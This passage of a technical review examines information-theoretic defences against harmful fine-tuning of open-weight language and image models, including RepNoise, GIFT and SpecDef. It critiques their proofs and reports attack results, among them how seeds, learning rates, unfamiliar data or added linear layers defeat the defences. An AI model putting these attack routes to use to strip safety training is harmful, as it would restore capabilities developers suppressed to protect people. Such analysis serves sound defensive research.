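Gradient ascent on the cross-entropy can also work against a compression penalty. Suppose that X determines a balanced binary label, that the network's output probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and that training minimises I(X;Z) − μ × cross-entropy. A network that ignores its input can reach an average cross-entropy of 2.3 nats by always giving the same label probability 0.99. To reach 4.6 nats, it must give the wrong label probability 0.99 every time, which requires Z to contain the label. The optimal Z is a copy of the label, flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^(4.6μ)). It keeps 0.03 nats of label information at μ = 0.1, 0.39 at μ = 0.5 and 0.64 at μ = 1. In this example, the optimal Z keeps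 some label information for any positive μ.

A uniform prediction is a safer target than a maximal loss, because a network can produce it without any label information. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this target for a code that should not reveal the label, because maximising the loss may be unstable. This target removes the incentive to keep label information in order to predict wrongly, but an output layer can still produce uniform predictions from a representation that contains the label.

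Wang and colleagues note that their loss might change only the classifier on top and leave the feature extractor almost as it was, so that a few labelled examples would restore performance. Their full loss therefore multiplies L_A by the MMD between the two domains' representations, which pushes the domains apart. A large MMD proves that Z contains information about the domain, but not that the label information has gone, since a code that stores both the domain and the label separates the domains perfectly. The evidence for the complete method is experimental. Six techniques for removing watermarks, including fine-tuning and pruning, failed against it.

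### What gradient ascent leaves behind

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, measured how much information about a class of images remains in a classifier that has supposedly forgotten it. At each block of layers, they estimated how much information the activations contain about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. They scaled the result so that 0 matches a network retrained without that class and 1 matches the original network.

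Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the score was still 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where the networks had to forget five classes. Training on random labels also brought accuracy to almost zero, with scores of 0.83 and 1.00. Jeon and colleagues then froze the encoders of several networks and trained new output layers on 2% of the data. Some of the encoders that had supposedly forgotten the class, including the one trained on random labels, recovered more than 82% accuracy on it. The retrained network's encoder recovered at most 41%.

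They also built a deliberately superficial method that changes only the last linear layer, training it to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. Training took 6.2 seconds, and the method beat every other on a standard test of whether a model remembers its training data. The encoder was unchanged, so the method scored 1 on the information scale by construction. It is a trained version of the binary counterexample, in which only the output layer hides the label.

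The paper's estimates come from InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information, so the low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. The low scores include 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet for the paper's own method, which uses a contrastive loss to collapse the features directly.

### Other added terms

The table sorts added terms by what they do to the information in Z.

| Added term | Effect on the information in Z | Consequence for the argument |
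|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction or information maximisation | Raises it once the weight passes a threshold | A lower total loss can mean more leakage |
| Distillation from another model | Sets a minimum | Compression cannot go below that minimum |
| Stability loss on ordinary data | Keeps what the ordinary task needs, and whatever correlates with it | The model may have to keep part of the secret |
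| Gradient ascent | Guarantees no reduction and can cause an increase | A high loss does not show that the model has forgotten |
| Any loss on an output with a path around Z | Lets the information move to the other path | I(X;Z) no longer limits the output |
| Adversarial training, Fisher penalty or invariance penalty | Varies | Supplies a property that a low I(X;Z) does not imply |

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Learning with Conditional Information Flow Maximization*, argue that compression discards information a language model needs for its task, so they maximise I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z). They add a term meant to remove harmful features, which in practice is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the weights of the first layers in the direction that hurts the model most. On 13 language tasks, the method raised the average score of the pre-trained model RoBERTa by 3.8%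 for classification and 1.9% for regression, and they also report better robustness to random and adversarial noise. These results count against the idea that robustness requires a low I(X;Z), but they do not show that raising I(X;Z) causes robustness, because the adversarial term could account for the gain.

Distillation can create a provable minimum. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, found that as an image classifier trained, its features separated the training classes better and better but became less useful for other data sets. They attribute this to excessive compression. To counteract it, they store a copy of the trained model and continue training with an InfoNCE loss that ties the current features Z to the stored ones, Z_old. Both depend only on the input, so the data processing inequality gives

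I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z_old;Z) ≥ ln K − InfoNCE loss,

where K is the number of candidates. With 256 candidates and a loss of 1 nat, Z must hold at least 4.5 nats about the input. The same inequality that supports the argument for compression here guarantees that the network has not compressed. Their test of usefulness, which trains a new classifier on frozen features, is also what a downstream attacker does.

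A stability loss, which keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary data unchanged, can force the representation to leak information about a secret part of the input. If the secret part agrees with the ordinary label 90% of the time, like the background in the image example, then any representation that stays sufficient for that label must hold at least 0.368 nats about the secret part, whatever the weight on compression.

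Stating the two goals as separate limits makes this conflict visible. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines feature unlearning with two tolerances, one for the information that the output reveals about the feature and one for lost utility. In the example, no model can keep the revealed information below 0.1 nats without losing utility. A weighted sum of the two goals would still have a minimum, but the loss value would not show which goal the model had failed to meet. The definition covers only the output, so it does not limit what someone can learn from the activations.

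### Paths around the representation

If the prediction also depends on a side input W, the limit becomes

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z,W) = I(X;Z) + I(X;W|Z).

A penalty on I(X;Z) does not constrain the second part, W. Once training adds a classification loss, the total loss is lowest when Z is constant and everything the classifier needs goes through W. The penalty is then zero, but the output contains as much information about the input as before.

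Skip connections create such a path if the penalty applies to a block's output before the network adds the block's input back in. Language models have another, because upper layers read the activations of earlier tokens as well as those of the current one. If the penalty covers only one token's activations, information can still reach the upper layers through the others. Penalising everything that passes from the lower layers to the upper ones closes both paths.

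### Terms that a guarantee needs

Some added terms, such as adversarial training and the Fisher penalty of Pensia and colleagues, provide a property that compression lacks. Jeong and colleagues use a reconstruction term for a similar purpose. They assume that corruption at test time may destroy some of the signals that predict the label, so a robust representation should keep all of those signals instead of only the few that are enough on the training data.

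Their network produces a second code Z_n, the nuisance code, next to Z. The classifier reads only Z. The objective adds two terms to the ordinary bottleneck: a reward for I(X;Z,Z_n), so that the two codes together can reconstruct the input, and a penalty on I(Z_n;Y), so that the nuisance code reveals nothing about the label. Their lemma concerns a corrupted input that still contains all the label information of the original. It states that Z keeps all of that information if three conditions hold on the corrupted input:

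1. Z and Z_n together determine the input exactly.
2. Z_n holds no information about the label.
3. Z and Z_n are independent.

The lemma's three conditions are not quite enough. For example, let Z and Z_n be independent fair bits, let the input X be the pair (Z, Z_n), and let the label Y be 1 exactly when the bits differ. All three conditions hold and X determines Y, but Z alone gives no information about Y. Under the three conditions, the chain rule gives I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Z_n|Y), so the lemma also requires Z and Z_n to be independent for each value of Y.

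Training also only approximates the conditions, and does so on clean images. A squared-error loss stands in for exact reconstruction, and a small network trained to predict the label from Z_n stands in for I(Z_n;Y) = 0. For independence, a second small network compares the joint distribution of the two codes with a standard Gaussian. This comparison suits the purpose because the parts of a standard Gaussian are independent, though matching an overall distribution gives little information about I(X;Z). On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the error rate fell substantially, from 26.5% with ordinary training to 19.5%.

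This guarantee does not cover secrecy, because if the training goal is met, someone who reads both codes can reconstruct the whole input. The reconstruction term helps against corruption but would defeat a defence against leakage.

### Invariance penalties for distribution shift

Invariance penalties use data from several environments to rule out the spurious features that compression can favour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known version, aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) expresses the idea as a penalty on I(Y;D|Z), where D is the environment. The penalty is zero if the environment adds no information about the label once Z is known.

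*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples that show why a model may need both compression and invariance. In the first, the genuine feature is a bit that equals the label, and the spurious feature is a bit that usually agrees with it. Many classifiers that give some weight to the spurious bit make no training errors and satisfy the invariance condition. Compression removes the spurious bit, because a code with both bits has higher entropy than a code with only the genuine one. In the second, the label depends on whether two genuine bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than they do. Compression favours the spurious bit, which is also shorter. Invariance rules it out, because its accuracy varies between environments.

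They then prove that a predictor with the lowest entropy, among all those that are accurate enough and satisfy the invariance condition, also works in new environments. When the genuine features determine the label up to noise, the proof assumes that every value of the genuine features in a new environment also appears in some training environment, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the genuine ones plus noise. They also show that without the first assumption, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success on bounded, cleanly separated features.

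The second assumption also matters. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reverses it by making the genuine feature depend on the spurious one. The spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other. In both, the genuine feature is the spurious one plus or minus 1, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature predicts the label perfectly and has zero entropy within each environment, so a predictor that uses it alone exactly solves the problem that Ahuja and colleagues pose. In a third environment, the spurious feature is 1 and the genuine one is −1 or 3, and this predictor is wrong half the time.

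The training also differs from the theorem, which concerns a constrained problem. The network minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss, an invariance penalty and the variance of the representation, which is used in place of the entropy. The error rates below are from a test problem where the genuine features determine the label.

| Training method | Three environments | Six environments |
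|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42% | 37% |
| Invariance penalty only | 45% | 46% |
| Compression only | 0% | 2% |
| Compression and invariance penalty | 0% | 43% |
| Training without the spurious correlation | 0% | 0% |

With six environments, adding the invariance penalty undid almost all of the benefit of compression, even though the theorem covers combining the two for problems of this kind. Ahuja and colleagues saw the same effect, though smaller, on a set of photographs and suggest that better tuning of the weights would help. Other work, however, such as *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), reports empirical support for adding a bottleneck to invariant learning.

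The form of the penalty also determines whether it can remove a spurious feature at all. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, solve a model in which a network multiplies a feature by two weights in a row. At the optimum, the strength with which the network uses the feature is

(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if this is negative. Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ how much its relation to the label varies between environments, μ the weight decay and m the curvature of the loss. The weights λ₂ and λ₄ belong to two kinds of penalty, one quadratic in the network's weights and one quartic.

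When a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, a spurious feature has strength 0.4 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty removes it at λ₂ = 2.4. A quartic penalty with λ₄ = 2.4 only reduces its strength to 0.12, and even λ₄ = 100 leaves 0.004. A stable feature with the same a but γ = 0.1 remains under the quadratic penalty up to λ₂ = 24, so any λ₂ between 2.4 and 24 removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. Methods that match the mean representation across environments use a quadratic penalty. The IRM penalty that Ahuja and colleagues add has a quartic leading term, which in this model shrinks a spurious feature without removing it.

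The formula is exact only for this small model. In experiments with ReLU networks, the two kinds of penalty behaved qualitatively the same way, but the thresholds changed. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties also began to damage the stable features at lower weights.

### Which guarantees survive an added term

A guarantee that holds for every setting of the weights still holds after any term is added to the loss, but one that holds only at the minimum of a particular objective may not. The cases above support this rule, with some qualifications.

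The leakage bound holds for every setting, but in the Gaussian example with λ = 2, it has to use 0.69 nats after training instead of zero. A smoothing certificate also stays valid for any weights, though the radius it certifies may shrink. A defender who adds loss terms can therefore keep the guarantee by measuring the upper bound on I(X;Z) on fresh data after training and reporting that number instead of the total loss.

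A bound that holds for "every setting of the weights" still assumes that the architecture and the noise stay fixed. The bound of Kirsch and colleagues uses the variance of the noise, so if an added term also trains that variance, the defender has to recalculate the bound. Adding a path around Z is worse, because the bound on Z then no longer covers the output. A Lipschitz certificate remains valid only if the new training procedure still enforces its constraint on the weights.

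A guarantee about the minimum can also hold after a loss term is added. In the Gaussian example, the reconstruction term does not move the optimum when λ is below ½. But the new objective needs its own proof, such as the one Ahuja and colleagues give for theirs, and the six-environment result shows that training may still not reach the minimum.

Fine-tuning by an attacker is the extreme case because it replaces the whole objective. Suppose a defender has trained the Gaussian encoder to a gain of 0.01, so that Z carries 0.00005 nats of information about X. An attacker runs gradient descent on the reconstruction error alone, with a step size of 0.1 and the best decoder at each step. After about 30 steps the gain passes 1, and Z carries 0.35 nats.

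## What happened when the argument was used against harmful fine-tuning?

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) applied the compression argument to language models whose weights an attacker already has. In its main experiment, an attack raised the harmfulness score of an undefended model to 0.73, but that of a model defended with RepNoise to only 0.12. The theorem behind RepNoise does not explain this result, because its proof has errors and the training code minimises a different quantity. The result also depended on the exact settings, as small changes brought the score back to about 0.75.

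### The threat and the loss

The attacker starts with a model that refuses harmful requests and trains it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The defender can change the model before release but not afterwards. The defender aims for weak resistance, as defined earlier, so a successful attack should take more training than the attacker is able to do. Rosati and colleagues also require the defended model to keep its ordinary abilities, still learn harmless tasks, and resist harmful examples that the defender did not use.

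Earlier research suggested that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. RepNoise tries to remove the underlying information. Its loss is

ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

The stability loss is the cross-entropy on harmless answers, and the ascent loss is the cross-entropy on harmful answers. The minus sign makes training increase the ascent loss. The noise loss is KL(p(Z|X) ‖ N(0,I)), which pushes the activations on harmful text towards Gaussian noise.

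Rosati and colleagues argue that the ascent term alone is too shallow, because earlier layers can still hold information about a harmful input even when the output no longer shows it. They cite the data processing inequality as the reason to add the noise term.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let θ₀ be the released weights and θ* the weights that minimise the loss on the harmful data. Theorem 1 states that the released weights from which training is least likely to reach θ* are the weights that minimise I(X;Z) on that data. The proof runs as follows:

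1. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, derived a formula for the probability that training moves a network from one set of weights to another. It multiplies a static factor, which depends on the loss at the two ends, by a reachability factor, which depends on the path between them.
2. A higher harmful loss at the start makes both factors smaller.
3. By a lemma from Wang and colleagues on non-transferable learning, a higher loss means a lower I(Z;Y).
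4. The data processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so weights that minimise I(X;Z) also minimise I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y).
5. Minimising I(X;Z) therefore raises the harmful loss and minimises the probability of reaching θ*.

Step 1 is a published result. Each of the other steps has a gap.

### What the inequality does and does not give

The proof uses Y for two different things. In the Markov chain it is the model's output, but in the lemma it is the correct next token in the data.

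If Y is the token in the data, I(X;Y) depends only on the data set, so changing the weights cannot change it. The inequality in step 4 is then also false in general. For example, if Z is constant, I(X;Z) is zero, but I(X;Y) is still positive because the harmful questions carry information about their answers.

If Y is the model's output Ŷ, the inequality I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z) is correct, but it applies only to the model the defender released. Fine-tuning attacks the model upstream of Z, so the new representation Z′ can hold as much information as the input provides.

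Part of the argument can be repaired. The chain Y → X → Z → Ŷ gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), and any predictor that reads only Z has a cross-entropy of at least H(Y) − I(Z;Y). A released model whose activations contain no information about harmful text therefore has a harmful loss of at least H(Y). This only sets a minimum on the loss, but step 5 needs the weights that minimise the information to also maximise the loss. The earlier gradient ascent example shows that the two sets of weights can differ, because the highest loss in that example required a representation that held the label.

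The lemma can't fill this gap. Its proof applies the data processing inequality to the wrong chain, and it assumes that all labels are equally common, whereas some next words in a text are far more common than others. Step 5 also needs the converse of the lemma, that lower information implies a higher loss.

Even a correct link between information and loss would not determine how long an attack takes. Suppose a defender takes a capable model and multiplies the activations by a gain of zero at a layer that all the information passes through. Z is then constant and I(X;Z) = 0, but an attacker only has to restore that one number. A model with random weights below the same zero gain also has I(X;Z) = 0, so Theorem 1 ranks the two models equally, but the attacker would have to train the second model's random layers from scratch.

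### Do larger gradients make the target harder to reach?

Achille and colleagues model training as movement down the gradient of a loss U, with random noise of strength D. The probability of moving from weights w₀ to weights w_f in a given time is

exp([U(w₀) − U(w_f)]/2D) × ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ (½|ẇ|² + ½|∇U|² − D∇²U) dt) dw.

The outer integral covers every path between the two points, ẇ is the speed of the weights along a path, and ∇²U is the total curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues remove the noise strength and the curvature term (which they call the divergence) and keep

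exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L dt) dw.

The paper acknowledges that the curvature term may play a major role. Since ∇L is a vector, the exponent needs a measure of its size. The paper says it omits exponents and fractions for readability, so the natural reading is the squared length |∇L|².

The static factor has the opposite effect from what the proof requires. Raising the released model's harmful loss from 1 to 3 multiplies this factor by e², or about 7.4, which makes the transition more likely.

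The reachability factor shrinks as gradients grow, but the static factor cancels this effect. If training follows the gradient exactly, then ẇ = −∇U, and the first two terms in the original exponent add up to |∇U|². The loss also falls at a rate of |∇U|², so these terms integrate over time to the total drop in loss. The reachability factor therefore contains exp(−[U(w₀) − U(w_f)]/2D), the reciprocal of the static factor. Only the curvature term remains, and the simplified formula sets it to zero.

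The cancellation appears in a loss with a single weight, L = ½kw², where w starts at 1 and follows the gradient to 0.

| Steepness k | Initial loss | Static factor | Reachability factor | Product | Time to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 |

Tripling the gradients leaves the product unchanged, and training finishes in a third of the time.

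A higher loss doesn't necessarily produce larger gradients either. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's score never exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats and the derivative's absolute value is 0.99. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss doubles to 9.2 nats, but the derivative's absolute value rises only to 0.9999.

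Rosati and colleagues also argue that the noise factors would only make the transition less likely, so the best weights without noise would also be the best weights with it. This does not follow, because noise can carry training over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Without noise, training from given weights takes a single path, which either reaches the target or does not.

### From the theorem to the training code

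The training code does not minimise I(X;Z), for several reasons.

Rosati and colleagues replace the KL divergence in their noise loss with MMD because they have only samples of the activations, not their distribution. They justify the loss by pointing out that Z would hold no information about X if p(Z|X) equalled the Gaussian. This justification works for the KL version, but the MMD version can be zero even when Z is an exact copy of X, as the earlier Gaussian example showed.

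Information can also bypass the activations that the noise loss measures. The loss applies to the output of each layer's feed-forward block before the network adds it to the skip connection, which still carries the word embeddings and the attention outputs. Rosati and colleagues tried other positions and found this one the most effective, but a bound on the information at that point would not limit what reaches the network's output.

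Finally, the code excludes the harmful questions from the noise and ascent losses so that the model can still understand and refuse the requests. It pairs each harmful answer with a safe answer to the same question and masks the tokens the two examples share. The noise loss therefore covers only the tokens of the harmful answer, and attention can carry information from the question into those tokens.

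The paper is also inconsistent about the weights. In the loss formula, α multiplies the noise term and β the ascent term, but the printed algorithm swaps them. The main experiment used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so the noise term had a weight of either 1 or 0.001. One appendix describes β as controlling the amount of noise, while another describes a small β as putting less importance on ascent. The printed algorithm also takes the logarithm of the ascent loss, which would otherwise dominate the total.

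### What the main experiments found

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from 2023, and BeaverTails, a data set of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The attacks varied in the number of examples and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Defence | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
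|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Stability and ascent terms | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, as a control | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

RepNoise was the only defence that gave significant resistance to all six attacks in the main comparison. A separate language-model judge, which rated answers from 1 to 5, gave results consistent with the classifier's. After being attacked, the model without a defence scored 4.27 and the RepNoise model scored 1.81.

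In these tests the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which is the best case for the defence. When Rosati and colleagues withheld one type of harm from the defence and attacked with it, the scores were still at most 0.14. The defended model lost at most two percentage points on standard ability tests and learned harmless tasks as well as the original. It became more cautious, fully answering 71% of safe but suspicious-sounding questions, down from 88%.

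The control with random weights raises a problem for the explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful knowledge. A random network has no harmful knowledge, yet training on 10,000 examples was enough for its text to score 0.82, which Rosati and colleagues attribute to the network mimicking the data set. If the defended model had only lost its harmful knowledge, it should have relearned it at least as easily, since it was already fluent. It scored 0.12, which suggests that the defence also made the weights hard to train on this data.

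A test on the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training supports the same conclusion. RepNoise lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the undefended model. If RepNoise had removed the harmful information, its effect should have lasted even without earlier safety training.

The defence also held on a larger Llama model and four Qwen models, with scores of at most 0.12 after every attack. Some of these low scores came from models that had stopped producing coherent text, so those scores aren't evidence of a working model that refuses.

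### What the noise term does on its own

An ablation removed one term at a time. Its columns show three attacks of increasing strength.

| Training loss | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| All three terms | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Stability and ascent, no noise | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Stability and noise, no ascent | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

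In the last two rows of the table, labelled "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent", "w/" must mean "without" rather than the usual "with". The caption describes the effect of removing the terms, and according to the text, the noise term without ascent left the model worse defended than the original. Only the row with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.74 fits that description.

The noise term is the part of the loss that the data processing inequality is supposed to justify, but without ascent it gave no protection. The weakest attack was much more effective against a model trained this way than against the undefended model, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.47. For the two stronger attacks, the scores differed by only 0.02 and 0.01, which is too small to count as harm.

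Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise without ascent may have made the representations more minimal, meaning that they kept less irrelevant information about the input and so became easier to learn from. If so, the result contradicts Theorem 1, because lowering I(X;Z) made the harmful task easier to reach. Alternatively, the MMD loss may not have lowered I(X;Z) at all, in which case the experiment does not test the theorem. They did not measure I(X;Z), so we can't tell from the ablation which explanation is right.

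The noise term contributes when ascent is present. Adding it to the other two terms cut the score under the strongest attack from 0.71 to 0.12. The proof includes no such interaction and treats ascent and noise as two ways of lowering the same probability.

### How fragile the defence is

Small changes to how the defender trained the model removed most of the protection. Every score below comes from the same attack, which used 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵.

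| Change to the defence | Score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Main settings | 0.12 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.74 |
| Two passes over the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| β ten times larger | 0.38 |
| β ten times smaller | 0.75 |

The undefended model scored 0.73, so five of the six changes left no protection. The result for two passes is particularly hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. A second pass should lower the training loss further, which should have strengthened the defence if that loss were a proxy for I(X;Z).

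The paper is inconsistent about seed 17. The text describes a model that withstood longer attacks than the main model did, but the table of seeds gives 0.79 and 0.77 for the two stronger attacks.

Rosati and colleagues chose their settings by searching over α, β, the learning rate and the number of passes. A full grid of the values they list has 630 combinations. They used seed 42 unless they stated otherwise. Settings that suit one seed may not suit another, so a defender should probably expect a worse score than 0.12 from a single attempt. They list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

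Stronger attacks also worked. A higher learning rate or a second pass over the harmful data was enough to defeat the main model.

The defence was weak against unfamiliar data too. Rosati and colleagues attacked the main model with 100 examples from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions with partly different categories, and the score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the attack used BeaverTails examples. When they continued the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples, the score after the attack fell to 0.01. The defence therefore protected against the kind of data used to train it, but a defender rarely knows which data an attacker will use.

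### Was any information removed?

Some evidence shows that RepNoise changes a model more deeply than gradient ascent does. Rosati and colleagues froze different layers during the defence and then ran three attacks.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
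| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence failed completely without changes to the earliest layers, so it cannot rely only on changes near the output. Oddly, the longer attack reached a score of 0.67 with only the last layer frozen, but 0.13 with the last twelve frozen. Run-to-run variation like that seen across random seeds could explain this.

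Rosati and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the activations of every layer, to measure how probable harmful text was at each one. RepNoise lowered that probability fairly evenly through the network, while the loss without the noise term lowered it mainly near the end. This difference in depth doesn't show how much information remains, because another decoder might still recover what the model's own output layer can't.

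Linear probes come closer to measuring information. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average activations at each layer to predict whether a question and answer were harmful. The probes were clearly less accurate on a version of the defence with β = 4 than on the original model. For the main version, with β = 0.001, accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

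The version that lost more information was also much easier to attack. In the search over settings, β = 4 gave a score of 0.65 after the strongest of the main attacks, compared with 0.12 for β = 0.001. If removing this information caused the resistance, we would expect the opposite order.

The probes also measure something narrower than the theorem's I(X;Z). They test whether the activations separate harmful from harmless text, a distinction that carries at most 0.69 nats of information. Attacking the undefended model made it far more harmful without making the probes more accurate, so a model can have this information and still refuse. Rosati and colleagues conclude that attacks exploit information the model already has. That fits the view that safety training hides abilities, but it means a probe for harmfulness can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

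### The same argument for image models

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to text-to-image models. An attacker may fine-tune such a model on a few images to bring back an artist's style or explicit content that the developer has suppressed. GIFT alternates between training on safe images and an immunisation step, which raises the loss on the unwanted images and pushes the activations towards noise.

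Abdalla and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue that lowering the information between the input and the activations also lowers the information between the input and the output. But the inequality only makes the information in the activations an upper bound on the information in the output. If the bound falls from 10 nats to 5 and the output has 2 nats of information about the input, those 2 nats need not change. As with RepNoise, the bound also applies only until the attacker retrains the encoder.

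GIFT's noise loss differs from the one in RepNoise. For each layer, GIFT draws Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the activations and minimises the squared distance between the two. If the activations for one image have variance σ², the average squared distance is 2σ², so the loss favours constant activations over random ones and is lowest when every activation in the layer equals the mean. The mean can still differ between images, and a single precise number is enough to identify an image, so the activations can carry information about the input even when the loss is zero.

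The tests covered 26 objects, ten art styles and explicit images, with separate pictures for defence and attack. On the objects, GIFT resisted relearning somewhat less than IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, but kept much more of the model's ability to draw other things. When the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style, a model protected only by erasing the style recovered it within about 100 training steps. GIFT prevented this for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures but still failed to apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. GIFT therefore delayed relearning in these tests, but Abdalla and colleagues do not prove a minimum length for the delay.

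### Slowing the attacker down

A different line of research drops mutual information and asks directly how quickly gradient descent can learn the harmful task. The 2025 paper *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* uses the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss. If the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction, a classical result for gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size is

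squared distance to the optimum after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start.

With κ = 10,000, the formula guarantees a reduction of only about 10% after 1,000 steps. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that a slowly falling upper bound does not prove slow training. For example, if a loss has two weights with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, and only the first starts away from its optimum, one step of size 1 reaches the optimum even though κ is 10,000.

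The 2026 paper therefore derives a lower bound on the remaining loss. For small enough learning rates η, and in slightly simplified form, it is

L_(t+1) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(t+1) (L₀ − L*) − (η/2) Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(t−i) |∇L_i|².

The sum has to include the gradient at the released weights, i = 0, which the printed formula leaves out. The bound stays high if the condition number is large and the harmful gradients are small. Step 2 of the RepNoise proof instead relies on large gradients. The defence in the paper therefore penalises how much the harmful loss would fall after one small step down its gradient.

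This theorem assumes that the harmful loss is strongly convex everywhere. A language model's loss is not, so the theorem motivates the defence but does not guarantee that it works.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of this approach led by Domenic Rosati, who also led the RepNoise paper, states that no existing method for resisting harmful training has theoretical guarantees. The study tests RepNoise and other defences by measuring how quickly models relearn hazardous biology knowledge. At the lowest learning rate, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B reached the target accuracy of 60% after about 93 steps, while the RepNoise model had not reached it after 510. At the four higher learning rates, the RepNoise model needed 30 to 40 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for the undefended model. Every earlier defence in the comparison failed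 once the learning rate varied.

Their own method, SpecDef, makes the loss curvature so large that only extremely small training steps are stable. It multiplies some of the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input, and inserts another matrix that cancels the multiplication. The model's outputs don't change, and neither does the information in its activations, because the rescaling is reversible. But ordinary training now diverges. Two models with equal I(X;Z) can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can train them, which contradicts Theorem 1.

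With adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, small multipliers could speed up training instead of slowing it. The 2026 study attributes this to the larger gradients, which is further evidence against the claim that large gradients protect a model.

The study then proves a limit on such defences. Let M be the largest singular value in a network of n weight matrices. An attacker who knows how the defence works can reduce this value to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers. If M is 10,000, the largest singular value falls to 100 with k = 2 and to 10 with k = 4. The defender can raise M by any factor, but the number of layers needed to undo the increase grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

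According to a second theorem, defenders can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, provided the network has bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions. Together, the two theorems cover every defence that leaves the model's outputs unchanged and slows training through unlimited curvature. The paper extends the conclusion to any method that maximises training time by arguing, without a proof, that the alternatives, such as trapping training in a bad local minimum, are impractical. The theorems do not strictly cover RepNoise, because it changes the model's behaviour on harmful text, and they do not rule out a defence that really removes a capability.

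### Immunisation against an unexpected attacker

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested whether immunisation holds when the attacker differs from the one the defender simulated. They evaluated four methods, not including RepNoise, on image generation and image classification, and ran some further tests on language models.

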